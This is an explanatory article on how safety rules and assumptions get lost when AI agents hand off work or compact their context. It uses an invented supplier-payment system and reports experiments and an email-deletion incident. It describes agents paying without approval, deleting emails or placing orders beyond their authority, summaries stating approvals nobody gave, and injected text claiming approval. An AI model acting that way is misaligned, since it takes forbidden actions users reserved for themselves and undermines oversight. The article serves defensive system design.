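# Handoffs between AI agents: keeping safety assumptions intact from one component to the next

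## What passes between AI agents at a handoff

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it has finished its task. A tool is any software that the model can trigger by writing a request in the right form, such as a database search, an email client or a payment interface. The model only produces text, and the code around it turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. At each step, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window, which is the text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results.

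A multi-agent system splits one job among several agents. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, defines it as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by code. Separate contexts let each agent read less, follow instructions written for its own part of the job, and work without tools it does not need. However, information that one agent has read is unavailable to the others until it is passed on. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work, information or authority to another. The handoff record is the message, summary, plan or data object that the receiving agent gets.

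Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations connected agents by design. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents for sub-tasks.

### The record and the history behind it

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, very little information can pass between a parent agent and a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts a fresh conversation with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file, its tool definitions and a single prompt written by the parent. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, which may summarise it for the user. A rule that the user typed earlier in the conversation therefore reaches the subagent only if the parent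 includes it in the prompt or the project file contains it.

Other frameworks do the opposite by default. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent in the company's software kit for building agents sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for its testing framework Inspect, describes filters for both the history sent to the receiving agent and what comes back. Microsoft's Agent Framework broadcasts every agent's response to all participants. Claude Code itself offers a "fork", a subagent that copies the conversation so far. Reid and colleagues also found that tightly scoped customer-facing systems tend to pass on the whole original context, which they think leaves little room for miscommunication.

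So the designer decides what passes to the next agent. The usual reasons for sending a record instead of the full history are cost, confidentiality and the model's limits. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* advises stopping a chain after three or four handoffs even with full history, because the accumulated text raises costs and can affect the model's performance. An agent that receives the full history may also act as if a rule in it were absent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, notes that agents may lose earlier instructions as the context window fills.

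Handoffs also occur inside what looks like a single agent. A long-running agent eventually fills its context window, and the harness replaces most of the history with a summary from which the next instance continues. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) treats that instance as a successor, which is in the same position as any other receiving agent.

### Four ways of arranging the agents

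In a pipeline, each agent finishes a stage and passes the result to the next. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security operation in which one agent sorts incoming alerts, specialists investigate them, and a last agent chooses the response. Each stage depends on the output of earlier stages, so lost details add up. If agent A summarises for B, and B summarises that summary for C, critical details are gone before C starts. Microsoft calls this context collapse. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a model complies with any request that does not trigger its safety training or conflict with its instructions, so a slight mismatch with what the user meant passes from A to B to C unchallenged.

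Anthropic recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents. The lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The subagents generally do not see the full task, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report, so they all depend on how well the lead agent divided it. When one subagent finds something another needs, the lead agent has to recognise that it matters and pass it on. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which the security subagent finds a flaw that changes what the architecture subagent should conclude.

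In a peer network, agents message each other directly instead of going through a coordinator. According to Anthropic's documentation, teammates in a Claude Code agent team message each other this way and can share a task list, whereas subagents report only to the conversation that started them. Without a coordinator, there is no central place where somebody might have all the information, so the agents have to build a common understanding through their messages.

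With shared memory, agents communicate by reading and writing a common database, folder or document. Findings become visible at once, and no coordinator can fail and halt the rest. But the handoff now has no addressee. One agent writes a file, another opens it an hour later, and the second has to infer what the file is and whether it still holds. (In one public experiment that Reid and colleagues recount, agents took the existence of an empty file as proof that the contact list in its name was real.)

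Production systems often combine these arrangements, and so does the following invented one. A company uses agents to prepare supplier payments. A member of the finance staff writes: "Check this week's supplier invoices and prepare the payment batch. Pay nothing until I approve it." Five components share the work:

- The lead agent reads the request and briefs the records agent and the preparation agent.
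- The records agent fetches the invoices and compares them with the supplier file.
- The preparation agent turns them into a batch, a list of payees, accounts and amounts, and passes it straight to the payment agent.
- The payment agent holds the tool that submits a batch to the ledger. It is the executing agent, the one whose actions have effects outside the system.
- The monitor watches the payment agent's tool calls and can block them.

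All of them can read a shared folder.

### Task, information and authority

When the preparation agent sends the batch on, it may pass along three different things: a task (submit this), information (these are the payees and amounts) and authority (you may now pay). Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish delegation from dividing up a job, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome.

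An agent can pass a task to another agent and still be responsible for the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two patterns for developers. In the first, a specialist agent takes control and owns the next reply to the user. In the second, a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and keeps ownership of the reply. OpenAI uses the word "handoff" only for the first, but information passes between agents in both, so both are handoffs in the wider sense.

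Authority often comes with conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for access control among agents, distinguishes several kinds of delegation, including authority that expires at a set time, authority that agents may pass on only a fixed number of times, and authority that needs several people's consent. The finance employee's two sentences authorise preparing the batch outright, but paying it only once approval has arrived. That condition is part of the authority, and if the preparation agent forwards only "submit this batch", the payment agent receives a task that looks fully authorised.

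The software may contain nothing that contradicts that impression. The payment agent's credentials work before the approval as well as after it, because technical permission is separate from the user's permission. The preparation agent has no access to the payment tool, but its message can still cause a payment. Security engineers call this the confused deputy pattern, in which a component that lacks a permission gets another component that has it to act on its behalf. Reid and colleagues argue that language models are especially prone to it because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt.

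### Four kinds of safety assumption

A safety assumption is a condition that must be true for a component to act safely, but that the component does not itself establish. The payments system depends on at least four, each of a different kind.

| Kind | In the example | Who relies on it | If it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No payment before the user approves | The payment agent, which cannot give the approval itself | Money leaves without consent |
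| Verification status | One supplier's new bank details are unchecked | The payment agent, and the user who approves the batch | Money may go to a fraudster's account |
| Division of duty | The records agent has looked for duplicate invoices | The preparation agent, which does not look again | The company pays an invoice twice |
| Fact about the environment | The payment tool writes to a test ledger | Any agent that submits a batch as a trial | A trial moves real money |

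A constraint is a rule that limits what an agent may do. Constraint loss occurs when the rule is missing or weaker in what the executing agent receives, whether or not the agent then breaks it. An unauthorized action occurs when the system does something the user forbade or reserved for themselves. A payment agent might lose the rule requiring approval and still happen to wait for it, so the absence of an unauthorized payment is poor evidence that the agent received the rule.

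Verification status is whether anyone has checked a claim, and who did. Every agent can pass on the supplier's new account number correctly while the note "not yet confirmed with the supplier" is lost after the first agent. Comparing the account numbers at the start and end would not reveal that the note is missing.

Companies have long divided duties so that the person who initiates a payment is not the person who approves it. When agents divide duties, the weak point is the scope of each duty. Suppose the records agent compared this week's invoices with each other, as its brief required, but not with those the company paid last month. It accurately reports that it "checked for duplicates", but the preparation agent relies on the mistaken assumption that this check included last month's invoices.

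Unlike the other things passed at a handoff, facts about the environment can change without any agent writing anything. If an engineer connects the tool to the live ledger, every plan that assumed the test ledger is out of date. Conversely, an agent that mistakes a test ledger for the live one may read "payment accepted" and report an invoice as settled when the supplier hasn't been paid.

### What it takes to share an understanding

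For two agents to have the same understanding of a safety assumption, the receiving agent's context must include the assumption, the fact that it is current, and who must act on it. The agent must also treat the assumption as binding, and its actions must depend on this information.

An agent can receive a message word for word and still misunderstand it. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues gives an invented example in which an agent that manages a power grid tells a communications agent that "Substation 7 is now stable". In engineering terms, this means the substation is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. The communications agent reads "stable" as "repaired" and invites residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

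A handoff can also preserve an instruction's content but weaken its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe handoffs in which a requirement that must be met before any action becomes a caveat that the next agent can acknowledge and set aside. "No payment before approval" becomes "the user would like to review the batch". An auditor searching the record for the word "review" would still find the topic mentioned.

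Being up to date matters most for approvals. Suppose a user approves a batch of twelve invoices, and the preparation agent then adds a thirteenth that came in late. The approval in the shared folder is genuine, but it was given for the batch before the change. Withdrawn permissions raise the same problem. Reid and colleagues note that in long delegation chains, a change of permission has to interrupt the agents while they work, because a check at the start of the task can't catch it.

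Finally, all the agents may have the latest version of the point and accept it, yet none of them acts on it. The records agent notes that someone must confirm the new bank details, and treats the matter as reported. The preparation agent copies the note and leaves it for a later stage. The payment agent cannot contact suppliers. The note reaches the end of the chain intact, but the bank details are still unconfirmed.

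### How correct parts make a failing whole

When the lead agent draws up its plan on Monday, the payment tool writes to the test ledger. The lead agent asks the records agent to collect and check the invoices. The records agent does so and reports that a packaging supplier has a new account that has not yet been confirmed. The lead agent then asks the preparation agent to build a batch from the invoices. It does not mention the approval rule, because preparing a batch requires no approval. The preparation agent fills in the batch format exactly, with payee, account and amount, but the format has no field for doubts. It marks the batch "ready", meaning complete. The payment agent's instructions are to submit batches that are ready, and the developer who wrote them took "ready" to mean approved.

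On Tuesday morning an engineer connects the tool to the live ledger for an unrelated job. The payment agent submits the batch. The monitor compares each amount with a limit and each payee with the supplier list. It finds nothing to block, so the money goes out, some of it to an account nobody has confirmed.

Each agent would pass a review against its own instructions. The lead agent did not relay the rule, but its brief to the preparation agent was sufficient for preparing a batch, and under this design it never wrote to the payment agent. No component was responsible for carrying the rule from the user to the payment tool. This illustrates a point Reid and colleagues made in 2025, that a set of individually safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

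### Loss and tampering

Nobody attacked the payments system, but an attacker could have caused the same result, a payment the user had forbidden. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for distinguishing loss from tampering because they call for different remedies. Loss happens when the lead agent leaves a requirement out of its summary, when software that shortens messages cuts it, or when the agent that assembles the final decision never checks the parts against it. Tampering happens when someone changes the requirement on purpose, as when an intermediate agent rewrites it in transit or a tool returns text saying that the requester has "revised" it. An invoice with the line "the finance director has already approved this payment" would be a tampering attempt of the second kind.

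Even without an attacker, summaries can add unsupported claims as well as omit information. Chu found a small share of summaries that stated approvals the record did not support, though nobody had planted them.

Chen and colleagues recommend guarding against loss by making each requirement explicit and checkable. Guarding against tampering requires integrity protection, such as a digital signature, which lets the receiver detect any change made after signing. A system needs both, because a well-formed forgery can pass a check of a record's structure, and a valid signature can cover a list that was incomplete from the start. In their experimental system, only the lead agent reads the user's request, and every later component depends on the list of requirements it extracts, so an error in that list remains a risk even when messages are signed. When the experimenters replaced the list with a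 correct one, in runs with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the unsafe decisions that had occurred despite the signatures disappeared. In the payments system, likewise, a signature would stop a forged message from altering the approval rule on its way to the payment agent, but it would not help if the lead agent had left the rule off its list.

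## How a requirement loses its force in a summary

The approval rule can also stay on the lead agent's list, reach the payment agent and still fail to stop a payment. Suppose the preparation agent does receive the rule and keeps this note with the batch:

> Do not submit this batch. The user has not approved it. Only the finance employee who requested it can approve it. Until they do, save the batch as a draft and ask for approval.

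Before passing the batch on, it shortens the note:

> Batch of twelve invoices complete and due on Friday. User approval outstanding, expected shortly. Next step: submit the batch.

Both notes mention the missing approval, which forbids a payment in the first note but is only background to an instruction to pay in the second. The second, shorter note has what Sun and colleagues call semantic availability (the information is still in the record) but not operational preservation (the information still limits what the next agent may do).

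They use the word "blocker" for an unmet condition that rules out certain actions until someone meets it, and describe it with four fields:

- **Stop status:** the action is forbidden for now ("do not submit this batch").
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first (the user's approval).
- **Owner:** who can make it happen (the finance employee).
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime (save a draft and ask).

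The short note keeps the prerequisite and loses the other three fields. The scheme fits rules that require an action to wait for an event. Other information that a summary can drop, such as who may read a document or whether anyone has checked a figure, needs its own fields.

### Five ways to weaken a blocker

Sun and colleagues wrote invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, sharing a document outside the company or changing an audit log. For each task, they fixed the goal, the permissions, one unresolved blocker and a list of possible actions before any model saw it. Three separate model calls then handled the task. The first, a reviewer with all the information, identified the blocker. The second wrote the handoff record, and the third, an executing agent, chose an action. The executing agent saw the record, the goal, some notes and the list of actions, but not the full policy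 or the state of the approval.

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes, or runs through these three stages, with six model configurations (five models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning). In every episode the reviewer had found the blocker and the permissions never changed, so any loss must have occurred after the review. The experimenters scored the record and the action separately. A record counted as weakened if it turned the blocker into a caveat or a later check, or if it omitted all or an essential part of the blocker.

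The conditions differed in how the blocker entered the record. The sample wordings below are invented for the payments system, and the percentages are from the experiment. Where Sun and colleagues tried several versions of a transformation, the table shows the one that weakened the most blockers.

| Transformation | How it might read in the payments system | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
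|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | "Batch checked, approval discussed, ready to go" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorption into a plan | "Submit on Friday as planned and get the approval on the way" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence on apparent agreement | "Everyone considers this batch low-risk" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferral of ownership | "The payment agent should satisfy itself about approval" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
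| Appeal to precedent | "The user approved a similar batch last week" | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| None (direct transmission) | The full note | 0% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues give examples from their own tasks. In a case of compression, the summary dropped the remark that an approval for one ticket was not transferable, and so applied it to a copy of the ticket. In a case of absorption into a plan, the record said that a summary could go to a vendor once confidential details were removed, although nobody had approved sharing it. In a case of convergence, an expired exception with a different scope became a reason to proceed, and the next agent was to escalate only if it still had doubts. In a case of deferral, a note in memory was taken as authorization, while the executing agent inherited a duty to get approval, with no approver specified. An appeal to precedent substitutes a past approval for the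 current one.

A deadline placed before the blocker weakened 34.2% of blockers, about half as many as a full plan did. In the matching control runs, where the blocker came before the plan, every blocker survived.

### Why damage and forbidden actions do not rise together

Compression over several steps damaged almost every record, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferral of ownership. Part of the reason is that a record is scored as weakened once it falls below a threshold, however far below it falls. In a separate comparison with 48 episodes per procedure, a light summary weakened 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff and two heavier procedures each weakened all the blockers, but the rate of forbidden actions was 54.2% for the ordinary handoff and 83.3% and 79.2% for the heavier procedures. The heavier procedures also added talk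 of consensus and delivery, so length alone may not explain their higher rates.

A requirement's force also depends on which fields survive. Sun and colleagues rebuilt damaged records with a single field restored, using 64 fresh records for each version. Without repair, the executing agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Restoring only the prerequisite lowered the rate to 73.4%, only the owner to 21.9%, only the fallback to 10.9%, and only the stop status to zero. Telling an agent that approval was missing therefore did much less to prevent forbidden actions than telling it to stop or what to do instead.

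The main experiment's results fit this. In the "restart state" condition, half the blockers were weakened but no record lost its fallback, and only 1.4% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Compression that kept a fixed set of fields weakened 27.8% of blockers, lost the fallback in 2.8% of records and led to no forbidden actions.

It is less clear why deferral is so harmful. One plausible but untested explanation is that the executing agent takes a record that leaves the decision to it as permission to proceed, but doesn't take a record with little detail that way. The scoring may also make the most heavily cut records look safer than they are, because the experimenters counted the safe fallback as the agent's choice if it requested no action and the record recommended none.

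Results pooled over all conditions also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning weakened 64.8% of blockers and had a forbidden-action rate of 58.3%, while GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% and had no forbidden actions. Extended reasoning did not reliably prevent weakening. In a smaller check with 68 episodes per configuration, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% of blockers without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it.

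### Repairing the record or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues compared two remedies by running each of 64 damaged records through two executing agents, which gives 128 runs per version. They repaired the record in some versions and changed only the prompt or the permission information that the executing agent received in others.

| Change | Agent recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
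|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Record: all four fields added | 99.2% | 0% |
| Record: all fields except stop status added | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Record: all fields except one of the other three added | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |
| Prompt: check the visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Prompt: strict authorization requirement | 85.9% | 0% |

The two remedies do almost equally well on the final action, but the prompt did not repair the records, and 95.3% of them were still damaged. A payment agent that checks for approval will hold the batch, but the note in the shared folder will still read "next step: submit the batch". Another agent may read that note tomorrow, or its contents may end up in a summary of the week's work.

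Both remedies worked, but each combined several elements, and the experiment can't show how much each element contributed. The comparison is therefore less clean than the table suggests. When the experimenters restored the fallback, they also made it the record's recommended action, so the repaired record specified what to do as well as what was forbidden. The prompt versions likewise showed the agent the proposed action and possible fallbacks.

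### How far these results reach

The executing agent had instructions to treat the record as authoritative, and to use the fallback if the record contained an explicit blocker but not if it contained only a caveat. An agent that read "approval outstanding" and went ahead was therefore following its instructions. The forbidden-action rates show how often an agent takes the forbidden action when it trusts its handoff record, and the rate fell to 1.6% when the prompt told the agent to check. These rates do not predict how often a deployed payment agent would pay without approval.

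The damage to the records is the firmer finding, because it occurs before the executing agent reads anything. But the experimenters chose conditions that make loss more likely, such as deadlines and repeated assurances of low risk, and it is unknown how often these occur in real work. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and short lists of actions. In the "several steps" conditions, a single model wrote both the imagined stages and the final record in one response, so these conditions did not test a chain of separate agents.

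Five judge models checked a sample of 240 records without being told the conditions. They rated the blocker inactive in 1.6% of the preserved records and 90.5% of the others. Their ratings matched the original scoring on overall force in 93% of cases but on ownership in only 65%, so the figures for lost owners are less reliable. Sun and colleagues also calculated that if 15% of the labels were wrong in the least favourable direction, the difference in weakened blockers would remain, but the difference in forbidden actions might not. The pattern reappeared in two widely used frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, though with only eight episodes per condition in each.

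### Rules lost when a harness shortens the history

Rules can also disappear in context compaction, when a harness replaces a single agent's history with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction affects side constraints, standing instructions on how an agent should carry out a task. Removing one leaves the goal intact, so the agent can carry on without noticing that the constraint is missing.

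Their first experiment follows an incident from February 2026, in which an assistant called OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction. They then continued each of 20 summaries five times, prompting the agent only to keep going, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule.

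The researchers then inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and compacted the conversations with eight methods. On average, 17% of the constraints survived, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. With a prompt that has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in long research sessions but 6.7% in long chats on many topics. Of 126 constraints that people had written into real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

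Newer models working on real sessions do much better but have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone. An instruction such as "Pay nothing until I approve it" belongs with the last two groups.

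In another test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, and their summaries lost more of these rules as compaction was repeated. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a lost rule. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

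*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested, in a controlled study, whether agents break a rule more often when a summary leaves it out. It gave seven models a company rule and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after the conversation was compacted once into a short summary, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Several judge models rescored 81 compacted episodes and found no violations in the 18 where the rule survived, compared with 40% violations in the 63 where it did not. The increase in violations was largest for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, at 50 percentage points. It was 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

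Chen also let one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's. There were only 15 runs per pairing, but the gaps are large. This suggests that a careful payment agent offers little protection against a poor summary, and that replacing the model that writes the records can affect safety.

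*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling what the summaries contained. Across four kinds of task, agents violated the limits on their authority in 87% of runs when the compacted history omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them. In one task, buying from a vendor, the agent placed a binding order it had no authority to place in 80% of runs without the limits and in none with them. Pressure to finish had a much smaller effect, raising violations by 3.2 percentage points across the main experiment. The experimenters removed the limits on purpose, so these figures show what can happen when a summary omits them, but not how often summaries do.

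### Why summaries drop rules

No study has established why requirements lose their force in summaries. Salle and colleagues hypothesize that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops rules because they are needed only to continue correctly. This fits their findings that requirements for the product survive best and that models dropped constraints even though the prompt explicitly asked for them. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation, also untested, that progress is naturally described in positive terms, such as what is done and what comes next, so a summary can leave out a prohibition and still read as complete.

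*You don't need long context* (2026), a paper on compaction for software work, observes that model summaries tend to weight all facts equally and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats. If so, a rule that the user gives once gets less emphasis than invoices that come up fifty times. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a constraint helped it survive, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions and little after thirty.

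They tested another explanation more directly, that a constraint fades with its distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. If so, halving the history should help early constraints most. With one method, survival rose from 36% to 59% for constraints at the start, from 57% to 70% for those in the middle, and from 80% to 81% for those at the end. This supports the explanation but does not show what in the model produces the effect.

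*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews these studies, suggests that the loss comes from rewriting rather than shortening. It cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarising did. This is weak support because the experiment counted solved tasks and, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so the task's rules could not disappear. Wang and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. Keeping only the last five turns of a conversation rewrites nothing, yet it lost almost every constraint placed at the start.

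A summary may also weaken information it keeps. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that after compression, recent events had less influence on an agent's next action, even where the agent could look up earlier observations. The summary may have omitted information or distorted the account of progress, or the agent may have made poor use of what remained. The experiments do not fully separate these explanations.

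### Carrying rules outside the summary

Asking the summarising model to keep every constraint only partly helps. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction for the long chats, the constraint survival rate rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

Keeping instructions in a separate channel worked far better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied any standing instruction into a list. The harness attached this list to the summary after compaction, so summarizing could not change it. Between 90% and 95% of constraints survived across the three kinds of conversation. Agents then chose the compliant answer to a two-option question in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%, roughly the rate for agents that had never seen the rule. Chen likewise found no violations once the harness put the rule back after each compaction,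 which took about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the payments system, the harness would copy "Pay nothing until I approve it" from the user's message and attach it to every record on the way to the payment agent.

The model that fills the list can miss requirements. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it caught 97% of preferences but 88% of limits on actions, which include the approval rule. An agent can also break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues restated the approval rule to the email agent after compaction, the agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these sessions, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and the tool had no approval check of its own.

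## Listing the assumptions that cross each boundary

The experimenters in these studies knew in advance which rule to look for, but the designer of a real system first has to find the rules and other assumptions, some of which aren't in any agent's instructions. One method for finding them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft. The four steps in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) are to define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios behind them. The method is based on the view that accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, which can happen even when no part of the system fails.

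### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the payments system, we need to consider only two losses: the company loses money, or a supplier does not receive money it is owed.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The designers cannot control whether an unconfirmed bank account belongs to a fraudster. They can control whether the system pays into unconfirmed accounts, so that is the hazard. The payments system has four:

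- **Unapproved payment:** the system pays a batch that the user has not approved. The company may lose money.
- **Unconfirmed account:** the system pays into an account that nobody has confirmed with the supplier. The company may lose money, and the supplier may go unpaid.
- **Double payment:** the system pays the same invoice twice. The company may lose money.
- **Missed payment:** an approved invoice is still unpaid after its due date. The supplier is out of pocket.

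Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention individual components. "The payment agent malfunctions" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other causes. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint on the whole system, such as "the system must not pay a batch that the user has not approved". A further constraint requires that, if the system does pay such a batch, someone must notice in time to recall the money.

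### The control structure in words

A control structure consists of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a control algorithm, which is its set of decision rules, and a process model, which is its internal picture of the process's state. A payment agent's control algorithm is the language model together with its instructions, and its process model is what its context implies about the invoices, the approval and the ledger. When Leveson and Thomas write that a controller "believes" something, they mean that its process model contains it.

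In the diagram, authority runs from top to bottom, so commands point down and feedback points up. The finance employee, at the top, requests the batch and approves or rejects it. The lead agent is below the employee. It briefs the records agent and the preparation agent, and receives the records agent's report. The payment agent is lower still. It issues payments to the ledger, at the bottom, and gets a confirmation back. The monitor is beside the payment agent, sees its tool calls and can block them. An engineer outside this chain decides which ledger the payment tool writes to.

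The preparation agent passes the batch to the payment agent, which is at the same level. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control, which involves authority and a goal, from the ability to trigger a response. The preparation agent has no authority to order a payment, so its batch is only information. But the payment agent has instructions to submit any batch marked "ready", so the mark works as a command.

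Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, and feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The payments system has both. No arrow carries the finance employee's approval to the payment agent, and the records agent learns that an account is unconfirmed but cannot hold a payment.

The analyst can also find missing arrows by working backwards from responsibilities. If the payment agent is responsible for paying only approved batches, its process model must include whether the user has approved this batch, and some message must supply that information. By the same reasoning, the model must also include which accounts are unconfirmed and which ledger the agent is writing to.

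### Four ways for a payment to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and state that the list is provably complete. The table applies them to the action "issue payment".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The payment agent does not issue the payment when the user has approved the batch and it is due | Missed payment |
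| Given when unsafe | The payment agent issues the payment when the user has not approved the batch | Unapproved payment |
| Given when unsafe | The payment agent issues the payment when nobody has confirmed one of the accounts | Unconfirmed account |
| Wrong time or order | The payment agent issues the payment before the records agent has finished looking for duplicates | Double payment |
| Wrong time or order | The payment agent issues the payment after the user has withdrawn the approval | Unapproved payment |
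| Stopped too soon or applied too long | None, if one tool call submits the whole batch | – |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. A single tool call has none, so this type would be marked "not applicable", but Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every such entry. Paying a batch of twelve invoices does have a duration if the payment tool takes one invoice at a time. The agent might stop after seven because a summary of its history lists the whole batch as paid, or keep paying after the user withdraws approval.

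The context in each row describes the actual situation, not what the agent believes. A row that read "The payment agent issues the payment when it wrongly believes that the user has approved" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analyst might then overlook an agent that never considers approval. A row stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. The monitor might block an unapproved payment, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, and in the earlier story the monitor found nothing to block.

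Each row also gives a constraint on one controller. The second row becomes "the payment agent must not issue a payment unless the user has approved that batch".

### Why the payment agent would pay without approval

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action comes about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller fails physically, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model does not match reality. Process-model flaws matter most at a handoff, because the receiving agent builds much of its process model from what others send it. In the payments system, the payment agent could come to believe that the user has approved the batch in any of four ways:

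- It receives wrong information, such as a summary that reports an approval nobody gave.
- It receives correct information and misreads or ignores it. "Ready" means complete, and the agent takes it to mean approved.
- Information arrives too late or not at all. The user withdraws the approval, but the note is still in the shared folder when the agent pays.
- The information does not exist, because the design includes no message about approvals.

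*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a spacecraft example of the first kind. A lander's legs vibrate as they deploy, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process model now places the craft on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the lander crashes.

Leveson and Thomas recommend writing scenarios out in full, because a list of separate causes hides the way they combine. For the second row of the table, the scenario might read:

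> The preparation agent completes the batch and marks it "ready", but the user has not approved it. The payment agent's instructions tell it to treat "ready" as approval, so it issues the payment. No message tells it whether the user has approved.

Renaming the mark "complete" would remove only one of the scenario's two causes. The payment agent would still have no way to learn that the user had approved.

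Other scenarios involve two controllers. The payment agent and the monitor can each stop a payment, and neither controls the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that such parallel controllers can suffer from diffusion of responsibility and from mistaken assumptions about each other's actions:

The user has not approved the batch. The payment agent proceeds because its instructions describe the monitor as the check on every payment. The monitor's developer assumed that the payment agent would wait for approval, so the monitor compares only amounts and payees, and the payment goes out.

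The gap in the duplicate check, where nobody looked at last month's payments, arises in a similar way. To catch such gaps, for each hazard the analyst can name one controller that must prevent it and check that this controller has the information and power to do so.

Some hazards can arise without an unsafe control action. The payment agent may submit an approved batch correctly and on time while the tool is still connected to the test ledger. Leveson and Thomas therefore have the analyst ask how each control action could be sent correctly and still not take effect.

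### What a check of each component misses

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out the consequences. For the payments system, the list would include a payment agent that submits a batch twice, a records agent that misreads an amount and a monitor that cannot load the supplier list. These failures are worth knowing about, but none of them happened in the story of the unapproved payment, where every component followed its instructions.

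Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing parts separately works only under certain conditions, such as each part behaving the same alone as it does within the whole. The mark "ready" does not meet this condition. A reviewer who looks only at the preparation agent sees a correct mark on a complete batch, and the danger appears only when the payment agent reads it. They also describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them and they could not be driven off, although no part of any car had failed.

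The second row of the STPA table leads the analyst to consider a batch that arrives without approval. An attentive analyst could add this case to an FMEA, but nothing in a list of component failures would prompt them to.

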